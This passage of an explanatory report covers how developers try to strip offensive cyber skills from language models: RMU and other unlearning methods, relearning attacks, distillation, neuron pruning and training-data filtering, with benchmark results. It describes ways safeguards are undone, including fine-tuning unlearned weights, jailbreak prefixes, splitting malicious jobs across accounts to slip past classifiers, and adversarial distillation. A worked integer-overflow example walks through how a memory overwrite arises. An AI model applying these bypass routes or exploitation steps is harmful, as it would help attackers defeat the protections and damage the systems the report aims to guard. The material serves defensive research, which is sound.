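# Separating cyber skills from general reasoning inside one AI model

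## What it means to separate a skill inside a shared model

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, face the design problem of separating cyber skills from general reasoning. Cyber skills are the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. Developers would like to offer one model that writes and debugs software for everyone without helping anyone attack computer systems, except perhaps customers they have vetted. This is hard because security work is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the standard example of an attacker who can identify a vulnerability and exploit it, and a defender who can use the same ability to patch it first.

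In 2026 the leading companies mostly handled the problem by restricting who could use which capabilities. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to a small number of approved customers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). The caution is understandable, since OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* (The Indian Express).

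Anthropic had gone further in April and kept a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes dramatic improvements in the model's reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. Withholding the model because of its cyber skills also kept its better reasoning and coding from general users, which a clean separation would avoid.

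*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) calls separately trained models for different users a gold standard but rules them out as too expensive, because each extra combination of skills needs its own training run. That leaves the developer with a shared model, which is one set of trained weights that serves many kinds of tasks and users.

### How a model acquires a skill

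A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it computes. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that did come next. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training program then uses the gradient of the loss to calculate which small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts the weights, and moves on to the next batch of text.

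Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies this procedure to an enormous mixture of web pages, code and papers. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can therefore improve at a skill through practice, without any text that describes it.

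The point of all this is performance on material the model never saw. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define training as lowering the error on a finite dataset, and learning as lowering the error on the wider population from which the dataset came. They also use a measure called cross-influence, which shows how one training example affects performance on another:

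cross-influence of *i* on *j* = P(*j* correct, trained on all the data) − P(*j* correct, trained on all the data except *i*)

A developer who wants to remove cyber skills can remove the influence of an exploit tutorial by deleting it from the training data. The combined influence of millions of ordinary programs on attack tasks is harder to remove, because the developer wants to keep those programs.

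### Knowledge, skill and permission

A separation can act on what a model knows, what it can do, or what it is willing or permitted to do. Knowledge covers facts, such as which flaw an old version of a library has or how a named attack technique works. Skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task, which is close to Roland and colleagues' informal definition of a capability. Permission covers which requests the deployed system will answer, and for whom.

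Evaluators already test the three in different ways. In the Frontier Model Forum's classification, knowledge benchmarks use multiple-choice and open-ended questions, capability benchmarks set practical tasks for agents (models that act through tools such as a command line), and safeguard evaluations send harmful requests and record the response. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others, since a model can refuse every request for ransomware and still be able to write it. The Forum cautions that safety training changes surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities, and that targeted fine-tuning can undo that training. According to the research summary in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), popular safety fine-tuning methods hide dangerous knowledge by making minimal changes to the weights, and the knowledge can come back through adversarial prompts or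 even by accident.

Cyber skill should be divided further into vulnerability finding, which is locating a flaw, and exploitation, which is turning that flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model received the vulnerable software and the patch that fixed it, so it did not have to find the flaw. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress towards an exploit. Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice on 21 of the 41, while no other model in the same set-up did so on any. A developer might therefore reasonably try to withhold only exploitation, so that defenders can still get help with finding bugs. It is unclear whether this separation will hold as models improve.

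### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest opportunity to separate a skill is in the training data. Data filtering leaves out chosen material so the model never learns from it. Choosing reinforcement-learning tasks also belongs to this stage, and it matters for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, commercial models whose cyber skills Anthropic held back.

A developer can instead include the dangerous material in training and try to confine what the model learns from it to weights that can be deleted. Gradient routing attempts this by controlling which weights each kind of training data can update. GRAM, a research method, uses gradient routing to give one model a removable cybersecurity module.

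A developer can still edit a model's weights after training. Unlearning edits them so that the model no longer shows knowledge the developer has selected. Refusal training also edits them, but to change which requests the model answers.

The last opportunity comes at deployment, when the developer leaves the weights unchanged and controls the requests. Classifiers, programs that screen inputs and outputs, block some requests, and the developer vets customers to decide who may send the rest. Roland and colleagues consider access tiers coarse because they apply to whole models and whole accounts, so a customer gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker in every area.

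As of February 2026, the industry relied heavily on controlling permission to use cyber skills. The Frontier Model Forum described methods that limit the capability itself, such as unlearning, as largely experimental and not widely used against offensive cyber skills.

### Removal, retention and robustness

In a successful separation, the skill is gone (removal), everything else the model can do remains (retention), and the skill cannot be restored with little effort (robustness). A developer who wants to serve vetted customers from the same weights also needs a way to turn the skill back on. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* includes this among its goals.

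It is not obvious what counts as removing a skill from a model. Researchers call the data whose effect they want to remove the forget data, and the data whose effect they want to keep the retain data. They usually compare the result of unlearning with a model trained from scratch on the retain data alone. Two training runs never give identical weights, so the formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues review compares probabilities. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must be close to the probability that retraining does, within a small factor and a small added error.

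That reference model can still get forget examples right. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes in which the forget data are two circles and a star, and the remaining data contain many circles but few stars. A model retrained on the remaining data fails on the star but still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the others. They propose calling this untraining and reserving unlearning for the removal of the whole concept, including every circle. Most of the literature uses one word for both. A developer worried about cyberattacks wants to remove the concept, which requires someone to identify the training examples that belong to it. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that this may be impossible in practice. It looks especially difficult for exploitation, because a bug report with a crash log teaches debugging and also part of how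 to carry out an attack.

Removal and retention can also conflict directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term machine unlearning, points out that under the retraining standard, if the forget data helped build a wanted capability, a model that truly matches the retrained one must lose that capability too. If exploit write-ups made a model better at diagnosing crashes, removal that meets this standard would take away some of that ability. The retention test should therefore concentrate on closely related skills, such as systems programming and memory debugging, because an average score over essays and history questions would barely change.

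The relearning test is the standard way to measure robustness. After removal, the tester fine-tunes the model on forget data and measures how fast the capability returns. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that such attacks have repeatedly been among the most effective ways to restore supposedly unlearned capabilities. A model that never saw the forget data will also learn something from them, so the tester compares the speed of the two models. If the treated model recovers the skill much faster than the other model learns it, the treated model's weights still held the skill and the removal method had only hidden it.

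The result of a relearning test depends heavily on the size of the fine-tuning set. Roland and colleagues used 512 text sequences per domain, about half a million tokens, and recorded the lowest loss the model reached. This gave the simulated attacker roughly one-eightieth of the data that each dangerous domain had contributed to training in their main experiment on real data, which was about 40 million tokens. They call this a limited adversary, and say they would expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to achieve partial recovery even from models that never saw the material. A relearning test therefore measures how hard recovery is for an attacker with a given amount of resources, but cannot show that recovery is impossible.

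### Holding the weights and sending requests

Only someone who can change the weights can carry out a relearning attack. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them and run the model without a classifier or monitoring. The developer cannot recall the copies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute described the growing cyber skills of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Controls on requests don't stop this kind of attacker, so the only defence is how well the removal resists relearning.

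Someone who only sends requests has fewer options. They can look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals. They can also split a malicious job into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts, both of which the Frontier Model Forum lists as ways past classifiers. The developer sees the traffic and can block an account or adjust a filter the same day. Imperfect measures are more useful here because the developer can sometimes see and fix their failures.

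Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It lets a person who only ever sent requests to the teacher end up holding weights with some of the teacher's skills. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented this as a safety issue and gave special attention to reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer.

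### A memory error, worked through

An invented example can help show how much of a cyber skill there is to separate. A program opens image files, each of which starts with a width and a height. It multiplies the two to decide how much memory to reserve, at one byte per pixel, and then copies in pixels until the file ends. It stores the product in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. Larger products wrap round to zero and continue from there, like an old car's mileage counter. An image 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high should need over four billion bytes, but the product wraps round to 65,536, so the program reserves only that many bytes. If the file claims those dimensions and contains 70,000 pixels, the program writes 4,464 bytes past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever it had stored there.

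| Part of the work | In the image program | Does an ordinary programmer need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading code | Seeing that the memory size depends on two unchecked numbers from the file | Yes |
| Tracking state | Following both numbers to the multiplication and noticing that the product can wrap | Yes |
| Forming and testing hypotheses | Building a file with those dimensions, running the program, studying the crash, trying again | Yes, this is debugging |
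| Knowing the type of flaw | Recognising an integer overflow and an unchecked copy | Yes, to avoid writing them |
| Controlling the overwrite | Arranging memory so that the extra bytes land on something that steers the program | Rarely |
| Getting past defences | Knowing techniques against sandboxes and randomised memory addresses | Rarely, outside security work |
| Assembling the attack | Planning dependent steps and debugging them until the whole thing works reliably | The planning, yes; the attack techniques, rarely |

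A good programmer already has the skills to find the flaw. The search ends with a file that crashes the program, which, as Cheng and colleagues point out, shows only that someone can reach the bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Specialist knowledge is needed only to exploit the flaw, and even that involves a lot of ordinary planning and debugging.

A developer can try to remove a model's specialist cyber techniques while keeping code reading, state tracking and hypothesis testing, which the model needs to program well. The main question is whether the model can use these remaining skills to rebuild the techniques, either during later training on other tasks or while working on a problem. Some of the missing knowledge is arbitrary, like a password, and can't be recovered by reasoning. Other techniques follow from how memory and processors behave, so a capable enough programmer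 can derive them, as the people who first discovered them did. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and exploit development is an obvious candidate.

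## Removing cyber knowledge from a finished model

Developers who find too much knowledge about attacking computers in a finished model would rather edit its weights than pay to train it again. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became the standard test of this approach, along with an unlearning method called RMU. Its experiments used an earlier generation of models, and the strongest one scored was GPT-4. Researchers in 2026 still use the benchmark's questions and compare new methods with RMU.

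### What the cyber questions ask

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The 1,987 security questions, called WMDP-Cyber, follow the stages of an attack. Some cover how attackers gather information about a target, and others cover well-known attack frameworks such as Metasploit. The set focuses mainly on finding vulnerabilities and preparing exploits. For these questions, the model has to reason about source code and assembly (a readable form of a processor's instructions), interpret binary data such as network packets, and know what various security tools are for. The set also includes some very simple exploit-writing tasks, so it tests a little skill as well as factual knowledge.

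Li and colleagues didn't want to publish a list of dangerous information, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is one component of it. They hoped that removing this knowledge from a model would also remove the dangerous information. They report testing this for biology but not for cyber. The test used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive, and accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

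*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a hand check of 128 of the cyber questions, 20 of which were harmless, such as one about which command changes a file's permissions. A model that lost only its dangerous knowledge should still get some of these 20 right. The model in that study started at 58% on the whole test. If it still scored 58% on the harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its total would be about 30%, so that is a more sensible target than the 25% expected from guessing on every question. For a model that starts at 44%, the same calculation gives 28%.

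### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, fine-tunes the model so that its activations go wrong on dangerous text and stay as they were on other text. It uses two losses, both measured at one chosen layer:

L_forget = average over forget-data tokens *t* of ‖M_updated(*t*) − *c*·**u**‖²

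L_retain = average over retain-data tokens *t* of ‖M_updated(*t*) − M_frozen(*t*)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

M_updated(*t*) is the list of activations for token *t* in the model under treatment, and M_frozen(*t*) is the same list in an untouched copy. **u** is a random list of numbers, scaled so that its squares add up to 1, which the developer draws once and then keeps fixed. The number *c* multiplies **u** to make it larger. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in two lists. The first loss is small when dangerous text produces the same large, meaningless activations whatever its topic, and the second is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before. The weight α sets how much the second loss counts relative to the first.

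Li and colleagues found that later layers process these oversized activations poorly, and that changing the weights in three layers was enough. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights, they set *c* to 6.5 and α to 1,200. Their cyber forget data came from GitHub documents on attack topics, and their retain data were Wikipedia text.

The researchers had also collected retain data much closer to the subject by searching for topics such as operating systems and systems programming. They left it out because RMU worked better when the retain data was very different from the forget data. Similar material risked teaching the model again what it had just unlearned. This is a problem for a developer who wants to keep the model's programming ability, because the retain data ought to protect skills such as systems programming.

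The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU, which Li and colleagues used to remove biological and cyber knowledge together. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and the last two columns show scores for two of them.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
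| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU brought all three models close to chance on WMDP-Cyber and reduced their MMLU scores by only one or two points. This was much better than the older methods in the comparison. The best of those on the cyber questions lowered Zephyr-7B's score only to 35.0%, and it also cut the model's MMLU score to 40.7%.

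The damage was greatest in subjects close to the target. Accuracy on the computer security questions fell by 20 points in Zephyr-7B and by 38 in Yi-34B, although these are introductory questions that any defender should be able to answer. Accuracy on college computer science stayed mostly intact (the rise in Mixtral is probably noise). The same thing happened when Li and colleagues used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B. Its accuracy on jurisprudence, which they meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

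They concluded that unlearning might be most useful in biology, where some knowledge is mainly offensive, while most cyber knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. For cyber, they suggested giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users the original.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

A model can fail a question because the knowledge is gone, or because something stops the model from using it. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but makes it harder to extract. Deeb and Roger (2024) define this distinction precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had instead been founded in 1949 and the training data reflected that, unlearning that truly removes the date should still produce the same weights, apart from the usual randomness of training.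 Deeb and Roger write this as I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another.

To estimate how much knowledge remains after unlearning, researchers collected facts that nobody could guess from one another and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning the 628 should not teach the model the 157, so if it improves on the 157, its weights must still have contained them. The tests mainly used Llama 3 8B, with RMU and two other unlearning methods, at settings that reduced accuracy on material meant to be kept by no more than 5%. For information from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

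Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP before using it, partly because some questions tested skills and partly because several relied on the same information. Their test depends on facts being independent, but skills are not independent, because practice on one exploit helps with the next. The 88% therefore applies to hidden facts, and a similar test for hidden skills would be much harder to design. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust when the model had learned the facts in a recent fine-tuning run. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how robust unlearning is.

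Li and colleagues had already found that an RMU-treated model's WMDP-Cyber score recovered when they fine-tuned the model on the cyber forget data. They had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private, and their results under those conditions were more encouraging. An automated search for jailbreak text succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps but had still failed against a treated model after 2,500. However, they tried only one biology prompt and one cyber prompt.

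Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) put RMU through much harder tests on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared it with NPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and with DPO, which they used as ordinary refusal training. They report mainly biology scores because the original and unlearned models scored much closer together on WMDP-Cyber, which made the cyber results volatile. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

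| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After treatment | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After a change to the activations only | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

A model can't learn a field of biology from ten retain examples, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. RMU was also easier to undo than refusal training, the protection it was meant to improve on. NPO held up best, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU. All of these tests needed access to the model's weights or activations. Łucki and colleagues also found a text prefix that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%, though they needed access to the model's internals to find it.

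The Alignment Forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* finds that RMU, an unlearning method, mostly works by flooding the model's activations with junk when the text looks hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence and recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. Some of that knowledge was not recovered, so RMU also seems to do something deeper.

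A model can even pass the benchmark without any change to its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects the model's activations while it runs. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, slightly below RMU's result, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. This could be a good safeguard for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without it.

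### Making the removal last

Newer methods have improved the scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP-Cyber accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy on two small models. But RMU already scored near chance on WMDP-Cyber and lost little accuracy on MMLU, so making the removal last longer would be a more important improvement.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a technique called BECON to NPO to make the model harder to retrain. After relearning from 60 examples, Zephyr-7B scored 63% on the biology questions with NPO alone, about the same as the untreated model, and 36% with BECON added. Sixty examples is a small attack, though, and an attacker who has the weights can use more examples and try many settings.

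*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes experiments in which an attacker fine-tuned an unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 biology questions, and the model was then tested on 255 others. The attacker could also vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. When the attacker tried enough learning rates, none of the well-known unlearning methods in the comparison prevented relearning, though some were never claimed to do so. A defence that works only at certain learning rates offers little protection once the weights are public, because attackers can choose the rate.

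*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* begins with an experiment in which an ordinary model was trained to imitate an ideal teacher, a model that had never seen the unwanted information. The ordinary model came to behave like the teacher, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted capability back. Imitating the teacher's outputs had evidently not removed the capability from the weights.

The results were different when the student began with random weights, and so had no hidden knowledge. If the teacher is an unlearned model that never displays its own hidden knowledge, such a student can learn the wanted behaviour without the rest. In the experiments, the student did not acquire the unwanted capabilities, so the teacher only needed to suppress them.

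The drawback is that training a new student is expensive. It has to learn language, programming and everything else again, which for a large general model means repeating much of the training expense that unlearning was supposed to avoid. The paper's own method, UNDO, is a compromise. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, damaging the weights without wiping them, and then distils the unlearned model into that copy. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but it also leaves more useful ability to rebuild. UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP and in simpler settings. Companies that already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones would spend little extra, because they would only need to unlearn first.

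Cyber skills are also difficult to remove by distillation because part of exploitation is ordinary programming. Distillation removes only what the teacher's outputs don't show, so a teacher that still programs well passes that part on to the student along with the rest of its programming skill.

### Whether a skill has neurons of its own

Removal would be much simpler if cyber skill occupied its own neurons, the small units that make up each layer, because a developer could then delete them. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether skills separate in this way. They wanted to cut a general network down to one narrow skill. A developer removing cyber knowledge wants to delete one skill and keep the rest, but both tasks require that skills can be separated.

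Their test is pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. For each neuron they measured how much the loss on the wanted task changed when they removed it:

score of neuron *g* = | average loss with *g* − average loss without *g* |

They then deleted neurons from the lowest score up. Pruning that protects one skill should destroy the other if the two use different neurons, but the unwanted skill will partly survive if they share neurons.

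The first test of this used small networks and an artificial task. Given a string of bits, the network has to determine whether certain bits contain an odd or an even number of ones (their parity). Extra bits at the start specify which positions to check. One version had four easy tasks, each covering four bits, and one hard task covering all 16 of those bits. When training included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion examples, and usually within 200 million. None of the 40 learned it when trained on the hard task alone.

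The likely reason is that a network can solve the four easy problems in its first layer and combine the four answers in its second. Without the easy problems, it has to learn a 16-bit pattern all at once. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that plenty of narrow systems learn well from narrow data. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to train on a large body of text first.

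Exploitation plausibly resembles the hard task, since it combines ordinary programming skills with some specialist techniques. If so, a developer could in principle remove the ability to combine these skills without removing the skills themselves, because they don't depend on it. But a network that already has the component skills learns to combine them far faster than one that doesn't, so a good programming model might relearn exploitation quickly even if unlearning had removed it. The comparison model in a relearning test therefore needs the same programming ability as the model being tested. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the model relearned quickly because it had retained some exploitation skill or because it could already program well.

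The pruning results were mixed. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of tasks, each with three easy tasks and a hard one that combined them. They pruned to protect the hard task in the first family and allowed a little retraining. After pruning as far as they could without losing that skill, they could often still recover some of the second family's hard skill. The amount depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning separated the two skills cleanly. Separation was often incomplete even though the families shared no tasks. Coding and exploitation overlap a great deal, so they are probably harder to separate.

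They then added a penalty called group lasso during further training on the skill they wanted to keep:

R(θ) = sum over neurons *g* of √(sum of the squared weights belonging to *g*)

Training now minimised the ordinary loss plus λ·R(θ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root groups each neuron's weights together, so the network can reduce the penalty by shrinking whole neurons to zero. Useful computation moves into fewer neurons, and the parts of the network that the wanted task doesn't need shrink away. After 10,000 steps of this training, more neurons could be pruned without losing the first skill, and the second skill could not be recovered at any level of pruning.

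So skills that start out entangled can become separable, at least in a small network, if training rewards separation. The penalty worked by protecting one narrow task and letting everything else decay. In a general model, the developer would have to protect everything except cyber skill, and any ability missing from the protected data could decay too.

Michaud and colleagues also tried pruning a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with Python code as the skill to keep. Performance fell quickly as they deleted neurons, but a little further training restored it. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python. Plain pruning followed by retraining looked more efficient, and it needed less data than distillation to produce a small Python model of a given quality. After retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores.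 Their method could not find a set of Python neurons separate from the rest. If Python as a whole has no neurons of its own, the narrower skill of exploiting programs probably doesn't either.

The pruning method was simple, and a better one might find boundaries that it missed. The team also didn't measure what the pruned language model could still do outside Python, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it lost any other skills. They also leave open whether a model's general ability is a big collection of task-specific circuits or comes mostly from one unified algorithm. A developer should be able to remove some of the circuits in the first case, but in the second can't remove the ability to attack software without losing programming ability, because the same part of the model does both.

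### What a multiple-choice score can show

A high score on WMDP-Cyber shows that a model knows things useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues noted that such a model may still lack the reasoning to combine them into an attack. This seriously limited models in 2024, but it is less reassuring now that Mythos Preview can build working exploits.

A low score is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues expected a model that scores badly to lack the knowledge needed for misuse, which is reasonable if the model depends on stored facts. But a model that has forgotten what every attack tool does could still find a flaw like the one in the image program using only ordinary programming skills. Multiple-choice questions also give the model no chance to try something, see it fail and try again, which is how most exploit development works.

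A score near chance can also come from a model that breaks down whenever a prompt looks related to security. After RMU, Yi-34B answered an exploit question with stray letters and punctuation. Until someone repaired it, the model would be no use to attackers or defenders.

Zephyr-7B's cyber score was also only 19 points above chance before unlearning, so a few lucky guesses can look like recovery. That is why Łucki and colleagues preferred the biology questions, and the BECON and learning-rate experiments used biology too. The evidence that unlearned knowledge comes back is strong, but much of it concerns biology, and almost all of it concerns answers to questions. To find out whether unlearning removes the ability to attack, researchers would have to test the model before unlearning, after it and again after relearning, each time giving it vulnerable software and a place to run it. They would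 also need to test it on ordinary debugging tasks, to see how much useful skill it had lost.

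## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Unlearning often fails because the knowledge stays in the weights. Data filtering is meant to keep it out from the start. The best results so far come from biology and medicine. Whether they carry over to cyber depends on how much of an attacker's ability comes from text that a filter can recognise.

### Filtering out biothreat material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some with text on dual-use biology and some without it. Their work was aimed at open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were for annealing, a final stage of training on higher-quality and more specialised text.

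The filter worked in two stages. First, a larger language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat topics, and a program searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data. This step took very little computation and cleared over 90% of the documents. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then sorted the rest into those that contained biothreat material and those that contained only ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

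The team tried two filters. The strong filter removed every document the term list had caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier for annealing, where it removed only 4.96% of the documents. The team replaced these with documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep plenty of science in the training data.

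The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. EleutherAI's blog summary, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the best filters lowered this to near chance and that the weak filter was the most effective. The original questions are a poor test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the other options, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. The team found no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension from filtering.

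Anthropic got a smaller effect when it filtered harmful knowledge out of its own pretraining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, a medium-sized model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance, with no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the biothreat documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' biothreat scores.

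The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since an attacker who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good fine-tuning data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous biological data would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering was much less effective when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the abstract, because they could use facts from it that they had not learned in training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

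This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could connect the filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. The problem is more serious for open weights, and O'Brien has warned on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve."

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

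A document filter keeps or discards each document whole, so removing one dangerous paragraph means losing the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. One of their sample documents is about a water-saving greenhouse and mentions salmonella in passing. A token filter can remove the mention and keep the rest.

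Some evidence suggests that short passages also matter. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A filter that removes whole documents would have to discard a lot of English to catch every French phrase.

Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical ability while keeping biology, its closest neighbour. The simpler of their two methods, loss masking, changes the training loss:

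L = sum over tokens *t* of *m*(*t*) · (−ln *p*(*t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability the model assigns to token *t*, given the tokens before it, and *m*(*t*) is 0 if the filter marked the token as medical and 1 otherwise. The model still receives the medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. The other method, token removal, uses the same loss and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This hides the medical content completely but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

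Marking individual tokens requires a classifier that understands context. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which could belong to virology or to computer security. To get training labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into features that people can roughly name. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated them more weakly. They then used these labels to train a classifier that uses much less compute.

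Researchers trained models with 521 million weights on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Filtering tokens was more precise than filtering whole documents, since it reduced the models' ability in biology less for any given loss of medical ability.

Filtering also worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size tested, the model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering weakened the model less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside medicine and biology.

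These are still small models, and Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Filtering may leave a model knowing so little about a subject that it is hard to train to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

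They suggest that the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. This could be a problem in cyber, where a developer might want the model to explain how to patch a flaw but refuse to exploit it. If both requests are equally unfamiliar to the model, it may not be able to tell them apart.

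### A standard for other methods, and its costs

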